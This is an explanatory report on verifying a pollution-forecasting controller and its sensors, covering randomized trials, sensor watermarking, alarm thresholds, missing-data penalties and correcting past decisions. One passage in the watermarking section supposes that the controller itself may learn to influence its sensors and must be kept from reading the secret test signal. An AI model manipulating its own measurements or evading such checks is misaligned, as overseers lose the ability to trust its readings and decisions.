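Suppose each winter has about 60 borderline days, on which the controller predicts a 50 to 60% chance of exceeding the limit. It would normally restrict traffic on all of them, but a random number generator cancels each restriction with a probability of 20%, and the city logs both the probability and the outcome. Because the days are assigned at random, a large difference between the two groups is probably due to the restriction.

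With 12 unrestricted and 48 restricted days, and a standard deviation of 8 µg/m³ between days, the estimated effect on PM2.5 has a 95% margin of

1.96 × 8 × √(1/12 + 1/48) = 5.1 µg/m³.

If the restriction really lowers PM2.5 by 6 µg/m³, one winter would barely be enough to detect the effect. Three winters would reduce the margin of error to 2.9 µg/m³. The unrestricted days would also give the controller training data it otherwise lacks, though only for borderline weather.

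The city should measure the air on these days rather than rely on the controller's labels. Mozer shows that applying one average correction to both groups leaves a bias equal to the difference between their label errors. Suppose the labels understate exceedances by 5 percentage points on restricted days, because the controller expects restrictions to work, and by 1 point on other days. After an average correction, restrictions would still look 4 points more effective than they are, however many checks went into it. Correcting each group separately removes this bias.

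The ethical objection is that the city would knowingly leave people in dirtier air. If a restriction lowers the chance of an exceedance from 55% to 30%, cancelling 12 restrictions each winter causes about three extra exceedances. Residents with asthma bear much of the harm, and nobody has asked for their consent. The defence is that the city does not know whether the restriction works, and without the trial it may spend years imposing a useless one or neglecting a better one. This defence is reasonable on borderline days, but it weakens as evidence accumulates and fails on days when severe smog is likely. At a minimum, the city should obtain an outside ethical review, announce the trial, exclude dangerous days and set a rule for stopping early.

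Randomly adding restrictions on days just below the threshold avoids most of the objection, because nobody loses protection and the burden falls on drivers and delivery firms. This measures the effect of restrictions on slightly cleaner days, which should be similar to their effect on days above the threshold.

Staggered introduction suits a new policy. If the city can't start restrictions everywhere at once, it can choose the order of the districts at random and compare those that have started with those still waiting. Both groups have the same weather, and every district eventually gets the policy. But traffic may move into the waiting districts. If restrictions lower PM2.5 by 6 µg/m³ in one district and raise it by 2 µg/m³ in the next, the comparison will show a reduction of 8 µg/m³ instead of 6.

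A threshold comparison needs no change in policy. Suppose that under the controller's 50% rule, pollution exceeds the limit on 47% of days with predictions just under 50%, and on 27% of days with predictions just over. Without restrictions, the second group's risk would have been about 5 points higher than the first's, so the restrictions reduce the risk by about 25 points, not just the observed 20. This works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. If the city also makes buses free on restricted days, the comparison measures the combined effect of both policies. If officials lower the prediction to 49% whenever there is a football match, the two groups of days are no longer alike.

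### Probing the sensors

When a system controls equipment that affects a sensor, the checker can test whether the sensor responds. *Dynamic watermarking* adds a small, secret random signal to the control input and looks for its effect in the readings. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains that a compromised sensor could otherwise use the known control input to calculate a plausible false reading. The sensor cannot separate the secret signal from ordinary random variation, so it cannot reproduce the right response without measuring the air.

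Consider a road tunnel where the controller sets the speed of the ventilation fans every ten minutes. Let x be the PM2.5 concentration, measured from its usual level, and let u be the planned fan setting. The secret signal is e and random variation is w:

x(next) = a·x + b·(u + e) + w.

The checker takes the reported readings z and computes

r = z(next) − a·z − b·u.

If the readings are genuine and accurate, r equals b·e + w. Therefore, r should correlate with the secret signal e by a known amount, and its variance should be b² times the variance of e, plus the variance of w. A recording of a quiet day would fail because it would not correlate with today's signal.

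Suppose the signal typically moves the concentration by 1 µg/m³ and random variation is 4 µg/m³. The expected correlation is then 1/√(1² + 4²) = 0.24. With n readings, chance produces correlations of about 1/√n, so after about 270 readings, or two days, the expected correlation is four times what chance would typically produce. The signal also adds wear to the fans and makes the air slightly less steady, raising the variation between readings from 4 to about 4.1 µg/m³.

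The method is far less practical for traffic restrictions. If small random changes to the rules moved the daily mean by 0.5 µg/m³, against ordinary variation of 8 µg/m³, the same test would take about 11 years.

In theory, a compromised sensor that passes both tests can add only a distortion whose average power is zero in the long run, so it cannot lastingly degrade control of the plant, according to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020). The method detects an attack but does not repair the data. Real tests also have to produce a result in limited time, and *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) aims to detect attacks above a chosen size.

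These results assume that the checker knows how the equipment affects the air, which here means knowing a, b and the size of w. According to *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017), some earlier tests for linear systems, in which the response is proportional to the input, covered a wide range of systems but only certain attacks, while others covered almost any attack but only certain systems. The paper partly closes this gap. Tunnel air is only roughly linear, and a lorry fire or a change in traffic could trigger a false alarm.

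A sensor that responds to the fans can still be badly calibrated. If it has always read 10% low and engineers estimated b from its readings, their estimate is also 10% low and the test does not detect the error. Probing therefore does not replace comparing the sensor with a reference instrument.

The signal must also be kept secret from whatever might falsify the readings. The controller can generate the signal itself if the concern is an outsider who has taken over a sensor. But if the controller itself may have learned to influence its sensors, the checker should add the signal in a separate device between the controller and the fans, and keep a record of the signal where the controller can't read it.

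## What to do when a check fails

When a tunnel sensor does not respond to the fans, or a street sensor disagrees with nearby sensors, the sensor may be faulty or the air may have changed. The city has to decide in advance how much evidence justifies an alarm, and what the controller should do until someone finds the cause.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The city's forty sensors produce 960 hourly readings a day. Suppose one reading in 2,000 is faulty, and a test catches 90% of faulty readings but wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. On an average day there are 0.48 faulty readings, so the test raises 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.43 real alarms and 0.005 × 959.5 = 4.8 false ones. Only 8% of these roughly five daily alarms are real, so an employee who dismissed every alarm without looking would usually be right.

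A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. In the table, the test flags a reading that differs too much from its predicted value. For good readings, this difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 µg/m³, and a fault shifts the reading by 20.5 µg/m³.

| Difference needed for an alarm | Faults caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
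| 14 µg/m³ | 90% | 4.8 | 8% |
| 17.5 µg/m³ | 73% | 0.45 | 44% |
| 20 µg/m³ | 54% | 0.06 | 81% |

Bonfires and construction dust make large differences more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the city should set the threshold from its own past readings.

A second test usually works better than a stricter threshold. If the city requires two independent tests to agree, and each performs like the original, the pair catches 0.9² = 81% of faults and wrongly flags 0.005² of good readings, or one in 40,000. About 94% of alarms are then real, and a false one occurs roughly every six weeks. However, missed faults rise from about 18 to 33 a year.

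This gain depends on the tests making different mistakes. Suppose the first test compares a sensor with its neighbours and the second compares the two particle counters inside the unit. A nearby bonfire may trigger the first test but should not trigger the second, because both counters measure the same smoke. If the second test instead compares each reading with the previous hour's, the bonfire could trigger both. The next table shows the effect, assuming the pair still catches 81% of faults.

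| Chance that the second test repeats a false alarm | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 0.02 | 94% |
| 5% | 0.24 | 62% |
| 20% | 0.96 | 29% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 14% |

On 4 December 2025, shared errors contributed to a false public warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The warning came from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) system that detects earthquakes and alerts people's phones within seconds. Five seismometers appeared to have recorded an earthquake. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three of them gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres were malfunctioning. The fourth was faulty, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The system's operations lead told KQED that this was its first completely false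 alert caused by a problem in the field.

The five stations therefore amounted to about three separate pieces of evidence. A city that wants several sensors to agree before it acts could count all the sensors on one communications link as a single source. Waiting for more stations would also help, but USGS has to issue alerts extremely fast. The city controller works with daily means, so it can wait an hour.

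### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to quarantine the source, so that the controller stops using the source's readings but the city keeps recording them, as it would for readings with failed signatures. The quarantine should cover everything that might share the fault. If a sensor fails after a software update, for instance, every sensor with that update is suspect. A sensor should return to use only after it passes a comparison with a reference instrument, even if its readings agree with the controller's estimate.

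The controller then has to run on fewer inputs. The city can prepare by rerunning past days, leaving out one source at a time, to measure how much the error grows. If the controller fills the gap with estimated sensor values, the city could require prior approval, as US rules do for predictive emission models. The remaining sources may also be less independent than they look. Without the forty sensors, the controller would depend on the four stations and a satellite map tuned to them.

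Decision rules can fail when a source drops out. Madrid city council's *Protocolo de actuación para episodios de contaminación por dióxido de nitrógeno*, approved in December 2018, divides the city into five zones. If the weather outlook is unfavourable, the first traffic limits apply when nitrogen dioxide exceeds 180 µg/m³ for two hours in a row at two stations in one zone, or for three hours at three stations anywhere in the city. One faulty station therefore cannot trigger the limits by itself. But the north-western zone has only two stations, so if one is in quarantine, the zone cannot meet the two-station rule on measurements alone.

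The other two responses are to hand the decision to a person or to take the cautious action, which here means restricting traffic. The choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary restriction and M the cost of failing to restrict traffic on a day that needed it. If p is the chance that pollution will exceed the limit, restricting is cheaper on average when

p > F / (F + M).

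Suppose F is €200,000, mostly in delays and lost trade, and M is €600,000, mostly in illness. The city should then restrict traffic when p exceeds 25%.

Losing data can change the decision even if the best estimate stays the same. Suppose the controller estimates a daily mean of 32 µg/m³ with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of exceeding 35 is 7%, so it does not restrict traffic. If quarantining data raises the standard deviation to 5, the chance rises to 27% and restricting traffic becomes the slightly better choice, even though there is no evidence that the air has become worse.

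A person is most useful when the decision is this close. At 27%, the expected cost is about €145,000 with a restriction and €165,000 without one, so someone who could establish the true level before the morning rush would save the city up to €145,000 on average. At 2%, that person could save at most €12,000. The person also needs evidence that the controller lacks, such as a reading from a portable instrument or a phone call to the fire service, because someone who sees only the controller's map can do little more than approve its estimate.

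Less disruptive actions can be taken on weaker evidence. Madrid starts by cutting the speed limit to 70 km/h on its M-30 ring road and the roads leading to it. If pollution stays high, it bans the most polluting vehicles from the area inside the ring road, and later from the whole city. With this approach, the city controller could lower the speed limit when the data is doubtful and wait for better evidence before imposing a ban.

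### Making missing data expensive

The fallback rule also gives people reasons to protect or neglect a sensor. Delivery firms gain from a failed sensor if missing data always means no restriction, and campaigners for quieter streets gain if missing data always means a restriction.

US power plants have operated for decades under a rule designed with such incentives in mind. Plants in emissions trading programmes must measure their emissions continuously and hold allowances to cover them. When a monitor gives no valid data, Subpart D of 40 CFR Part 75 prescribes a substitute value, which becomes less favourable to the plant as the monitor's availability falls:

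availability = valid operating hours / all operating hours × 100.

The calculation normally covers the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, or a year of continuous running. The table gives the rules for sulphur dioxide from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. "Recent" means the last 720 valid hours. The last column applies the rules to a 30-hour gap at an invented plant, where readings from the hours on either side average 210 ppm.

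| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Value for the 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | That average or the recent 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 260 ppm |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: same average | That average or the recent 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 290 ppm |
| 80% to below 90% | Highest recent value | Highest recent value | 400 ppm |
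| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Maximum potential concentration | 1,000 ppm |

If the true concentration was 210 ppm throughout, a plant in the bottom row would need almost five times as many allowances for those hours as it should. A plant that can show its pollution controls were working has milder options. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a plant can also avoid substitution by using a certified backup monitor, so plants benefit from preparing a good fallback.

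Gaps are rare under this system. From 2015 to 2019, plants substituted only 0.6% of the hourly values they reported (EPA, 2021). In about 42% of the substituted hours, they had to use the methods most likely to overstate emissions. The median availability of sulphur dioxide monitors was 99.8% at the end of 2020 (EPA, 2021). These figures are consistent with the penalty working, but there is no comparison group of similar plants without it, and regular testing may also help keep gaps rare.

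The rule is lenient towards short gaps at plants with good records. A monitor with perfect availability could miss 438 hours before falling below 95%. If a plant's pollution controls fail for 20 hours and the concentration rises to 500 ppm, but the monitor is off for exactly those hours, the plant reports 210 ppm. Switching the monitor off deliberately would breach the duty to measure continuously, but the substitution formula would not penalise the plant. An auditor should check whether short gaps coincide with problems in the pollution controls.

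### Monitors that stop when bad air is forecast

In the US, state and local agencies run outdoor air monitors, and their areas face expensive requirements if the readings exceed federal limits. A monitor normally has to produce at least 75% of its scheduled samples each quarter, and EPA ignores the missing days. Suppose a 90-day quarter has 84 days at 10 µg/m³ and six at 50. The true mean is 12.7 µg/m³, but if the monitor misses the six high days, the recorded mean is 10 and the data are still 93% complete.

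The economists Yingfei Mu, Edward Rubin and Eric Zou investigated whether this happens in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. They began with a particle monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City, New Jersey. It stopped for 13 days in September 2013, when officials deliberately caused huge traffic jams by closing lanes to the nearby George Washington Bridge. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

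Local agencies issue public alerts when they forecast bad air, so the alert dates show when officials expected high readings. The economists compared the monitor's record around 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014 with its record in the surrounding weeks. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days. That share fell by 10 percentage points in the seven days centred on an alert, and by 28.6 points around the alert day. To test whether chance could explain the seven-day drop, they drew 5,000 sets of 21 random dates to replace the alerts. Only 1.4% of these sets produced a change as large.

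The test flagged 11.7% of 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, or about 159, using data from 2004 to 2015. It wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary monitors, so around 68 of these flags could be due to chance. A flag on a single monitor is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove misconduct. The overall pattern is stronger evidence. About 60% of the flagged monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas, including 23 of the 86 tested around Phoenix, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flags. Monitors in counties that already violated federal limits were also more likely to be flagged.

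EPA officials suggested to the economists Mu, Rubin and Zou that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The economists reply that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks. They also found that weather data could not predict the gaps. In an interview with Resources, Zou added that US pollution is unlikely to be bad enough to make the equipment fail. The evidence makes selective gaps hard to dismiss, but it can't show who switched off a monitor or why.

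To estimate what the flagged particle monitors had missed, the economists used readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving the closest ones the most weight. About 2.7% of the missing days would have exceeded the daily limit of 35 µg/m³, or 0.8 days a year for each monitor. Even so few days could matter in a county close to the limit. Many monitors had no close neighbour, so the method covered only 39% of the missing values. A model based partly on satellite data covered the rest and gave similar results.

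The economists suggest filling gaps with such estimates instead of ignoring them. Copying the power plant rule exactly would be riskier for the city. A power plant controls its monitor and pays for the substitute values, but a broken city sensor could automatically trigger restrictions on drivers, who have no control over it. The city could use realistic estimates for daily decisions and reserve pessimistic values for its official record of exceedances, where the city itself would bear the penalty. It must also keep the pessimistic values out of the controller's training data, or the controller will learn to overestimate pollution.

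### Correcting past decisions

A failed check raises doubts about earlier readings too. US agencies test gas monitors every two weeks with a gas of known concentration. If a monitor fails, the agency voids all its readings back to the last test it passed. This may discard many good readings, but it also removes any bad ones taken since that test. Under the quarterly audit for stack monitors, readings from before a failed audit still count, so bad ones can stay in the record.

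The city can often correct readings instead of discarding them, if it has kept four kinds of record:

- The raw readings, including those it rejected or quarantined.
- Every version of the correction formulas, gap-filling software and controller, with the dates of use.
- A code for each value that shows whether a sensor measured it or software estimated it. US power plants already attach one to every hourly value.
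- A list of decisions, with the readings and software versions behind each one.

Suppose a comparison on 1 March shows that twelve sensors read 10% low, and they last passed a test on 1 December. The city first uses the list to find every decision since 1 December that relied on those sensors. It then reruns each decision with corrected readings and the controller version that made it, because a newer version might give a different answer for reasons unrelated to the fault.

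The start of the fault is usually unknown, so the city should run the calculation twice, once as if the fault had lasted the whole three months and once with the original readings. A day that the controller put at 34 µg/m³ might rise to 35.5 in the first case and stay at 34 in the second, and the city should record that day as uncertain. If both results exceed the limit but the city imposed no restriction, the mistake had another cause, such as a software error or an official who overruled the controller.

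The city can correct its published count of exceedances, refund fines from restrictions that the correct data would not have justified, and retrain the controller without the faulty readings, but it can't undo the exposure to polluted air. It should also notify anyone who received the data. If the regional agency or the satellite provider keeps using the faulty readings, their maps could feed the same error back into the controller.

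These records have to last longer than the longest interval between checks. If the city compares each sensor with a reference once a year but deletes raw readings after six months, it cannot correct the first half of the period in doubt.
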